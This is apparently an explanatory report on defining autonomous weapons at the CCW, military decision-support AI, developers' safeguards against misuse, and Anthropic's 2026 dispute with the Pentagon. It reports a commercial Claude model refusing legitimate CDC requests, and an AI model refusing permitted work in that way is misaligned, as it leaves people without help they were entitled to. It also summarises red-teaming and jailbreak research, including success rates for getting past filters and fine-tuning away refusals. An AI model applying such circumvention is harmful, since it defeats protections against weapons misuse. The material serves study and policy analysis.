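The second half of sub-paragraph (a) makes the most difference. The December draft did not specify which human decisions would exclude a weapon. A soldier who marks one truck on a screen has intervened in selecting it, but someone could also argue that the soldier has only set a parameter. The adopted text excludes the weapon because the soldier determined the specific target.

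The new wording also affects whose decisions count. The opening refers only to the person operating the system, so a programmer's earlier work does not make a weapon less autonomous. But the exception in (a) extends to anyone planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack. If a planner at headquarters picks out one particular bridge, the weapon can therefore fall outside the text, even if the soldier who launches it makes no choice.

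The condition about loss of life was the most disputed. The United States wanted lethality in the opening sentence, and on the afternoon of 31 August the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, added "with lethal force". He told delegates that he needed the phrase to get consensus, according to the United Nations transcript. Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon that took a civilian's limb but not their life would no longer be covered. Pakistan's delegate warned against any wording based on results, because nobody could then classify a weapon until it had fired.

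The adopted phrase, "results in loss of life", sounds like the kind of wording Pakistan feared. Adding "is capable of" largely solves the problem, because the test then depends on what the weapon could do rather than what happens in a given attack. A weapon that can kill therefore stays within the definition even when someone uses it to destroy an empty truck. But a weapon that can only injure people or disable equipment appears to fall outside the definition, however independently it works.

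Delegates also argued about time. Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer a weapon operates. For example, an officer might pick out a column of trucks that a drone reaches six hours later, after ambulances have joined. The Chair proposed applying the exception only if people determined "the moment of engagement" as well as the target, in order to deal with weapons that lie dormant. Britain objected that nobody fixes the exact moment at which a mine, loitering munition or guided missile strikes. Turkey complained that the change would make the text cover loitering munitions even when a person had chosen their targets.

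Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, which Brazil, France and Ukraine preferred. When the Chair explained the sub-paragraph on the last day, he discussed only who determines the targets and did not mention timing. The officer in the example seems to have met that test by choosing the column, even though the column later changed.

### What the Chair and Turkey put on record

Paragraph 25 was among the last parts to be settled. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the Chair was still asking delegates not to discuss it because the wording might change. The next day, shortly before the group adopted the report, he stated for the record how he understood the text. Both accounts come from machine-made United Nations transcripts, so individual words may be wrong.

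The Chair's first point was that the text applies to systems based on what they can do, not on their main function or intended purpose. China had proposed limiting it to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield, which might kill someone in extreme circumstances. India had also wanted the wording "designed to". The Chair replied that armed forces often use weapons for purposes other than the original one, and cited the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved highly effective against tanks.

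A design test would work especially badly for converted civilian technology. Nobody designed a camera drone to kill, so a manufacturer or an army could argue that its target-finding software was only an addition to a peaceful product. Under a capability test, the drone's classification would depend on what it can do after someone has armed it.

The Chair also addressed groups of targets. Bangladesh and several other delegations had asked for "a group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each target. The Chair kept "specific group of targets" because he thought the alternative made the word "group" redundant. He said the phrase means a group that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular military formation. If they specify only a category and the system chooses targets within it, the text still covers the system.

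"The four tanks beside that bridge" is therefore a specific group, while "any tank in this valley" is a category. Some cases fall between the two and are harder to classify, such as when an officer names an armoured battalion spread over 20 kilometres among similar vehicles. The officer has identified a formation, but the software would have to determine which vehicles belong to it.

No delegation challenged the Chair's reading when he invited comments. Turkey then recorded several reservations. It regards paragraph 25 as a description that leaves future understandings open, and it accepted the report on condition that it creates no new legal obligations and does not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. It also repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Its delegate called the exception in (a) "dear to our heart", perhaps partly because Turkey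 exports armed drones.

### Where the weapon ends and the network begins

Aurel Sari, who also wrote the paper on target selection, thinks the phrase "operating together" may include too much. He explains in a post for EJIL: Talk! that the older phrase, "functionally integrated", limited the text to components that a weapon needed to work. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the older phrase the station would not have been part of the weapon.

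"Operating together" could describe a looser arrangement. In a modern network, one sensor may notice a possible target, another may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Sari adds that on a literal reading, a component might count merely because it can contribute. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict, requires for new weapons. By the same reasoning, a commercial satellite or a camera drone that supplies images could become part of a weapon system.

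When he introduced the phrase, the Chair said it "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old wording but that delegations would be less likely to interpret it in different ways. The United Arab Emirates disagreed at the time, calling the old wording more technically precise and suggesting that the new one might be broader. Bangladesh also foresaw uncertainty about networks.

The negotiating record supports the Chair on individual components. The United States, which had objected to "functionally integrated", wanted to make clear that the system as a whole performs the functions, rather than its separate parts. Australia said the old phrase was not meant to cover software that only provides information to an autonomous weapon, though it was open to clearer wording. The change was meant to remove confusion, so it is unlikely to have brought weather stations into the definition.

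Sari's point about shifting networks is harder to answer. Pakistan accepted the new phrase on the understanding that it includes systems whose components are spread across separate units, and Brazil welcomed it for a similar reason. If a camera drone finds a truck and sends its location to an armed drone, which attacks without anyone's approval, the text should cover the pair even though neither drone could do this alone. Excluding such pairs would create an obvious loophole, but including them means a civilian product can become part of an autonomous weapon through a software connection its maker doesn't know about.

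### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to four weapons and one piece of software. It omits the Chinese and older British definitions because none of the five meets either. Italy's definition gives much the same results as paragraph 25.

| Case | US directive | ICRC | December 2025 draft | Adopted paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship defence gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, with a supervisor | Autonomous | Inside | Inside, since it can kill an aircraft's crew |
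| Pressure-activated landmine | Directive does not apply | Autonomous in a rudimentary way | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Autonomous | Autonomous | Inside | Inside if it searches for a type of radar; outside if people chose the particular radar |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its operator marked | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Probably outside | Outside |
| Maven, which recommends targets | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Outside | Outside if people determine the targets |

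The Phalanx, an American-made ship defence gun, uses radar to find incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it fires without waiting for a person, who might have only seconds to react. The ship's crew decides when to switch it on but does not choose which missile it fires at. It normally shoots at objects, but it can kill people. In 1996 a Japanese warship's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both of the aircraft's crew members survived.

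Czechia warned against a text that would automatically include defensive weapons such as the Phalanx gun. It stressed the difference between setting criteria in advance and determining a specific target, but under that distinction the Phalanx seems to count as autonomous, because its crew sets only criteria. States that want to exempt defensive guns would probably need to do so explicitly in a later agreement.

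A pressure-activated mine fires without an operator, but it is doubtful that it "identifies" or "selects" anything, since it responds to weight, whether of a soldier, a child or a cow. A sea mine that listens for the sound of a particular class of ship more plausibly identifies its target. The ICRC's approach avoids this problem because it depends on whether the surroundings trigger the weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that echoes the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans such mines.

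**Anti-radar loitering munitions.** Israel's Harpy can circle for hours, detect an enemy radar signal and dive into its source. Its users choose the area and the types of signal, but they may not know which radar it will attack, or whether any will be switched on. Harpy is the clearest example of an autonomous weapon among the five, and armed forces have had it since the 1990s. If its users sent it after one air-defence radar they had already located, the exception in (a) could apply.

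The jammer raised the composite drone's autonomy on several engineering scales, but it makes no difference under paragraph 25, because the operator had already determined the specific target by marking the vehicle. This holds even if the tracker loses the vehicle and follows a similar one by mistake, although the drone would then hit something nobody chose. The text would cover Russia's V2U if, as Ukraine says, it selects its own targets.

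The opening of paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, but the exception in (a) depends on what people do in a particular attack. A drone that can either search for its own targets or attack one its operator marks always has the required capability. When the operator marks a truck, the exception seems to exclude the drone from the definition, but the drone may be included again on its next flight. This works for rules about how soldiers use a weapon, but it is awkward for rules about development or sale, which apply before anyone has planned an attack.

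### Decision support and the Iran war

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person who makes the decision. The Pentagon's Maven system, which the software company Palantir supplies, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find targets and plan strikes, but it does not fire weapons.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people worked in parallel and some had probably studied targets before the war. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance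 on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If officers approved the target using old information, they might have made the same mistake without AI, though more slowly.

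SIPRI concluded that the characterization in the group's rolling text would not cover AI decision-support systems, which Israel has reportedly used to inform targeting in Gaza. The adopted text probably doesn't cover them either. This can seem perverse, since the text would cover a gun that shoots down missiles but not software that helps to choose targets across a whole country. Some participants have argued that such software raises similar concerns and falls within the group's mandate, which refers to emerging technologies "in the area of" autonomous weapons.

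There is a reasonable case for treating the two separately. When a person makes the decision, an investigator can ask what that person knew and whether they checked it. France also pointed out that a system outside the characterization still must comply with international humanitarian law. But a person may approve a recommendation without really examining it, and paragraph 25 does not set a minimum amount of time or understanding.

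Suppose software compiles a list of 200 buildings and an officer approves it with one click, without looking at the buildings. The Chair's explanation requires the people responsible to have determined the specific group of targets themselves. It is hard to say that this officer did, though someone could argue that approving the list was enough. If the software then sent the list straight to armed drones, the software and drones together might count as an autonomous weapon. They would not if the officer had examined each building. Investigators would need good records to tell these cases apart.

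### Why states want narrow or broad definitions

A state's preferred definition depends largely on the consequences it expects from calling a weapon autonomous. The Pentagon can use a broad definition in its own directive because the main consequence is an internal review, from which it exempts many supervised defensive weapons. In Geneva, where the text might lead to a treaty, the United States insisted that the definition require lethality, even though its own directive covers non-lethal force. It said that a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons should include lethality, and the group's mandate does use the word "lethal". But the condition also reduces the number of weapons that any treaty would affect.

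States that own or sell a particular weapon have a similar reason to keep it out of the definition. Czechia was concerned that a definition might cover air defences, and Turkey that it might cover loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons. China's 2018 list would let a state support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. A more principled reason for a narrow definition is that it can keep negotiators focused on the most dangerous systems and make agreement easier. Ukraine's delegate said that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on whether states were ready to accept it.

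Supporters of a broad text worry about loopholes. Mexico opposed the terms "lethal" and "by design" because it thought they would exclude a range of systems, and Switzerland stressed that the law protects civilian objects as well as people. France argued that a characterization can safely be broad because it bans nothing. The ICRC called the July version of paragraph 25 workable and urged states not to narrow it. But it wanted separate rules for the most dangerous uses, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

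A broad definition makes a total ban on autonomous weapons harder to accept. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) defined them as weapons that can independently select and engage targets using the information they gather and the limits programmed into them. She found that armed forces were already using such weapons. A total ban based on her definition would require navies to give up guns that protect their crews from missiles, which few would accept. A total ban based on China's list would be easy to accept, but it would leave the Harpy legal.

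## What can developers do to prevent misuse?

Developers can make misuse harder and catch some of it early. But no safeguard is reliable on its own, and many stop working once a model's weights are public. Developers have the least control when the user is a government, which can interpret the law for itself and switch to another supplier.

### Identify, evaluate, act

SIPRI and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, want developers to practise responsible innovation, which SIPRI breaks down into three steps. Researchers identify the risks and benefits of their work, evaluate how likely and how large each one is, and use the answers to guide what they build and how they release it. They do this during development, when changing a design is usually cheaper. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), from the two organisations' joint project,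 helps students and engineers apply this approach to the misuse of civilian AI.

The steps apply to chatbots as well as robots because they are not specific to any technology or threat. For the same reason, developers cannot use them to determine how much risk to accept. SIPRI thinks responsible innovation could prevent or reduce most of the risks it examined, but its evidence that current measures work comes largely from what companies told it.

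### A camera drone that follows people

A hypothetical small company makes a drone that uses tracking software to film cyclists and skiers. Engineers who think mainly about collisions could easily overlook the worst uses, so the company asks outsiders for help, including a former soldier and a charity for stalking victims. They identify three possible misuses.

| Possible misuse | Likelihood and harm | Possible change | Cost to ordinary users |
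|---|---|---|---|
| Someone follows a person who has not agreed to it | Fairly likely, since it takes no technical skill; usually harms one person at a time | Follow only a person who carries a paired phone | No automatic filming of wildlife or strangers in a race |
| A security service tracks protesters | Depends on who buys the drones; could harm many people | Check large buyers and leave out face recognition | Slower sales to legitimate organisations |
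| A soldier or militant moves the tracker to an armed drone | Less likely, since free trackers exist; could kill | Keep a minimum distance from the person and lock the software to the company's own drones | Fewer close shots, and outside programmers cannot build on the software |

These changes would work best against people with little technical skill. Few stalkers can rewrite a drone's software, so requiring a paired phone would probably stop many of them. But a good programmer who obtained the code could remove the minimum distance. An army could use a free tracker instead, in which case the company's restraint would prevent very little. The company might therefore focus mostly on preventing stalking, even though an armed drone would do more harm.

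Some robot makers already use comparable measures. SIPRI mentions geofencing of the kind DJI used for its no-fly zones, and methods Boston Dynamics developed to detect when someone arms one of its robot dogs or fires a weapon from it. A drone could similarly check for unexpected weight, although a grenade and a heavier camera might put much the same load on its motors.

### What large AI companies do

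Large AI companies combine several safeguards, so a user who gets past one may still be stopped by another. They start by testing what a new model can do. In benchmarking, experts write questions on a subject such as virology, and software scores the model's answers. This is quick and makes models easy to compare, but the score can be misleading if the questions were in the training data. In red-teaming, experts or other AI systems pose as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. Red-teaming can reveal problems that a fixed list of questions would miss, but it is expensive and depends on the testers' imagination. For example, before OpenAI released two early models, its testers concentrated on malware and political deception. According to SIPRI, users also tried to produce spam for a dubious medical product and role-play racist fantasies.

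Developers then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Many also add filters, which are usually separate AI models that check the user's requests and the main model's answers. Filters can slow replies and block harmless questions. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases.

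Once the model is in use, the company can monitor activity and ban accounts. Monitoring uncovered the misuse cases in Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat reports. The company can also limit how many requests a user makes or block users in certain places. For sensitive work, it may ask for government identification or admit only approved organisations. These checks can keep a dangerous ability from the public while leaving it available to a hospital or a security team.

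Developers can also release a model in stages, giving some users access before others. In April 2026, after briefing officials from several government agencies, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected users its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Defenders could then look for flaws before attackers had a model of similar strength.

Most large developers have published safety frameworks, documents that explain which dangers the company tests for and how it responds. SIPRI lists 12, from companies including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and all of them treat misuse as a priority. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as significantly helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and requires stronger protections once a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded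 in 2023, acknowledges that such thresholds are hard to formulate. Two companies could use the same wording but reach opposite decisions because they interpret "significantly" differently.

### How well the safeguards hold

Safeguards have improved, but determined experts still get past them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters designed to block help with weapons. Across 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around the model's refusals, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge that February, four of 339 participants got past the filters on all eight test questions.

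Even a 4.4% success rate matters, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had that chance, someone who made 50 would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that monitors its users might ban the account long before the fiftieth. Filters and monitoring are therefore much more useful together than separately.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the institute's experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. But between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from minutes to hours. Most criminals are less capable than these experts, so the safeguards probably stop many people who attempt misuse.

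Monitoring often catches attackers late. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign only after the operators had broken into several organisations. Banned users can also return under another name. The companies SIPRI consulted said their measures had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. They may well be right, but their assessment cannot include misuse they did not notice.

Commitments can also weaken under competition. SIPRI cites reports that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led Google and Anthropic to bring out their own models sooner. A developer that spends an extra three months on testing bears the whole burden of the delay, while everyone benefits from the safer product. SIPRI concludes that companies cannot solve this problem by regulating themselves and that governments need to set minimum standards.

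### Uneven practice in companies and universities

Small and medium-sized companies told SIPRI that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. They often have no one assigned to consider misuse, whereas a large American developer can hire biologists to test its model. At an online roundtable, representatives of smaller companies asked for simple tools such as checklists, self-assessments and basic ways to screen customers. SIPRI drew these findings from discussions rather than a representative survey, but the difference in resources is clear. This difference matters because a small company may make a specialised product, such as drone software or a protein design tool, that a large developer's safeguards do not cover.

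SIPRI found the large companies inconsistent in their efforts and unevenly transparent about how they manage risk. Their frameworks explain the general approach but give few technical details, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether a test was demanding. Company representatives replied that publishing more could help attackers get around the protections, and that they preferred to share details with each other and with government institutes. This is a good reason to withhold the exact questions in a weapons test, but a weaker reason to withhold how many experts took part or what score would have stopped the release. Companies' terms of use can also discourage independent researchers from testing the safeguards.

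SIPRI found that university science and engineering courses generally do not teach students to assess how others might misuse their work. It names New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn among the exceptions. Many large universities have a review board that can advise on such questions, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves, and junior ones often do not. Careers depend on publishing, so researchers gain little by delaying a paper to consider its risks.

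SIPRI and UNODA have tried to fill part of this gap with workshops in which master's and doctoral students play attackers and defenders. According to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), the workshops in Tallinn and Lisbon had 18 participants each. Workshops this small can be used to test teaching materials, but only universities can reach most of the people who will build AI.

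Researchers can also leave out the most dangerous details when they publish, as scientists did after using a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules, or they can release a version of their model with fewer abilities. Withholding information makes it harder for other scientists to check the result, so it works better for a few sensitive details than for a whole study.

### Should developers release their models' weights?

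Most of the measures above depend on the developer running the model, so they stop working once someone has downloaded the weights. The user can switch off any separate filters and train the model further until it stops refusing.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data may be a more lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, such as through a search tool. The method is also poorly suited to cybersecurity, because a model trained without material on software flaws cannot help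 fix them.

Openness has benefits. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments, which is difficult when a company can change or retire its model at any time. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to a supplier. Smaller companies can build products without depending on a competitor, and defenders in poorer countries can adapt a model to local languages and systems. SIPRI says that restricting access could increase tension between states with and without advanced AI, but also warns that open models could help armed forces and malicious users.

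The argument for keeping a model closed also weakens as open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by about half a year. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The two estimates measure different abilities, so they do not show that the gap halved between October and December.

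If these estimates are roughly right, a closed developer's safeguards delay widespread access to a dangerous ability by months rather than years. That time is valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair software or improve DNA screening. But an American company achieves little in the long run by keeping its model's weights private if a Chinese developer publishes a similar model a few months later.

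A developer could judge each release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download. A small translation model would add almost none, while the first open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a virus would add a great deal.

### When the user is a government

A company can turn misuse into permitted use by changing its terms, as Meta did with Llama, its family of open-weight models. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) reported that researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the researchers' use unauthorised. But they already had the weights, so Meta had no technical way to stop them. It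 is unclear whether Chinese forces used ChatBIT.

Within days, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, use Llama. Military use of Llama therefore counted as misuse by the Chinese government but was approved for the US government. There are arguments for treating the two governments differently, but they are political judgements about whom to trust, and the software does not reflect them.

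Other developers have also become more willing to work with armed forces. In January 2024, OpenAI removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses but still banned using its products to develop weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. SIPRI links this shift to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and to the change of leadership in the United States. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

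### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department fought over who sets the limits on military AI. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

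Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these terms. The commercial version of Claude can detect some harmful activity as it happens and may intervene. The government version's monitoring system only records a risk score for each request and cannot interrupt the model. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests, so it might never have known if an agency had broken the terms.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded a new contract clause that would allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two. If it didn't, he said, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using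 the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The government's main argument is that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, not a technology company. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said this after an early court victory in April, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A second argument is that a commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will not refuse a lawful order during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026)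 argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might combine records it already holds into detailed profiles of millions of people without breaking any rule. Amodei also said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

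The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. That statement does not restrict later use, although it makes the practical disagreement look small. The ban's wording is also open to dispute because official definitions differ on which weapons count as autonomous.

Each side has identified a real weakness in the other's position. "Lawful" is a poor limit if the law has not caught up with the technology, but company terms are a poor substitute for law because unelected people write them and can change them quickly, as Meta, OpenAI and Google have shown. The government's response is harder to defend. It could have protected itself from an unreliable supplier by buying from someone else, without trying to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the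 military.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it. In the first case, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had failed to follow the required procedures. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She also noted that on 4 March, just after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

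Her finding does not fully remove the worry about reliability. A model's training can make it refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening, as happened when the CDC used Claude. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, which should reveal many such refusals.

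The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion on the other designation. On 25 September, it ruled two to one that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and had not retaliated, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

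The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from military contracts under one law. Judge Lin struck down the designation under the other law and blocked both the ban across the federal government and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

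Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, the Pentagon's technology chief said 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). Even if Anthropic wins in court, its terms will bind only customers who choose to buy from it.

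## What can governments do about misuse?

Governments can require competing companies to take the same precautions and can block sales to other countries. These powers work best when misuse depends on a large supplier, such as an AI developer, a chip maker or a DNA manufacturer. They do much less to stop an attacker who already has a downloaded model or a drone from a shop.

### Why companies need common rules

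SIPRI calls responsible innovation a collective action problem, because a careful developer pays for precautions that benefit everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each earn $10 million from a new model if both test it thoroughly. If only one does, it launches late and earns $5 million, while its rival earns $12 million. If neither does, both lose customers after a scandal over misuse, and each earns $7 million. Whatever its rival does, a company earns $2 million more by skipping the tests. So both skip them and earn $7 million each instead of $10 million.

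A $3 million fine for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice for both companies. But if only one company's government imposes the fine, that company tests and earns $5 million, while its foreign rival skips the tests and earns $12 million. This is why SIPRI wants governments to coordinate minimum standards internationally. The problem is smaller if customers will pay more for a well-tested model, as some hospitals and banks might.

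Companies accept part of this argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly supported national AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks. But the largest developers told SIPRI that they preferred light national rules to international ones, and generally favour voluntary pledges. They worry that strict regulation would help competitors in countries without it. Academics and civil society groups were keener on enforceable rules. AI practitioners from countries with little AI industry were more positive about an international system, partly because many saw no other way to correct harms that fall mainly on poorer countries.

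### Export controls on chips and drone parts

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or customers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and American companies such as Nvidia design most of the best ones. Officials hope to slow Chinese AI by limiting the supply.

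In January 2026, the United States eased its controls on chip exports to China and began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters also need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company outside China. The requirement dated from 2023, but Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Chinese companies had bought chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

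A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to close this gap (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It restricts chip sales to outside data centres that could serve companies from more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

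The rule relies on data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including who ultimately owns them. These businesses profit from the sales they are supposed to question, and an owner can hide behind several companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

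Chip controls also affect misuse only indirectly. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, but people can use one over the internet or run smaller open-weight models on ordinary computers. The Chinese state-sponsored group in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case used Claude, so it did not need smuggled chips.

Drone parts are difficult to control because they are cheap and have many peaceful uses. China, the main supplier, began to require licences for certain drone engines, lasers and thermal cameras in September 2023. But an official who sees an order for 10,000 small motors cannot tell which will power crop sprayers and which will power drones carrying grenades, and traders can route orders through a third country. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *The Militarization of Technology*, add that more companies and research institutes now contribute to military equipment, which gives criminals,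 terrorists and abusive governments more ways to obtain it. Many of these suppliers presumably have little experience with export licences.

### Do controls slow rivals or help them?

Supporters of chip controls argue that a hostile programme with fewer chips will train weaker models and run fewer copies of them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said the November rule would help "protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

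An essay in Lawfare calls the controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". It argues that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during the three years in which the controls were tightened, and that trying to deny China chips may have sped this up. On OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, the share going to Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

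Those figures show that Chinese models are popular on one platform, where their low prices attract developers. They are weak evidence about whether the controls work, because nobody knows whether Chinese companies would have closed the gap sooner with unlimited chips. The controls also had holes that officials spent 2026 trying to close, so the record shows only what imperfect controls achieve. A critic could fairly answer that some chips will always get past controls because they are so valuable.

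Controls can also cause resentment in countries that are not their main target. None of the five countries in the November rule is on the arms embargo list, yet buyers there now face extra checks because of what someone else might do with the chips. This gives them a reason to look for a Chinese supplier. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly argues that American limits on models could let Chinese developers win in foreign markets.

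The case for export controls is stronger against armed groups than against China, because armed groups are less able to build their own supply. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* warns that such groups could use AI tools against civilians, and recommends combining export controls with assessments of a technology's likely effects. But armed groups seldom need the advanced chips that current controls cover.

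### Testing before release in the United States

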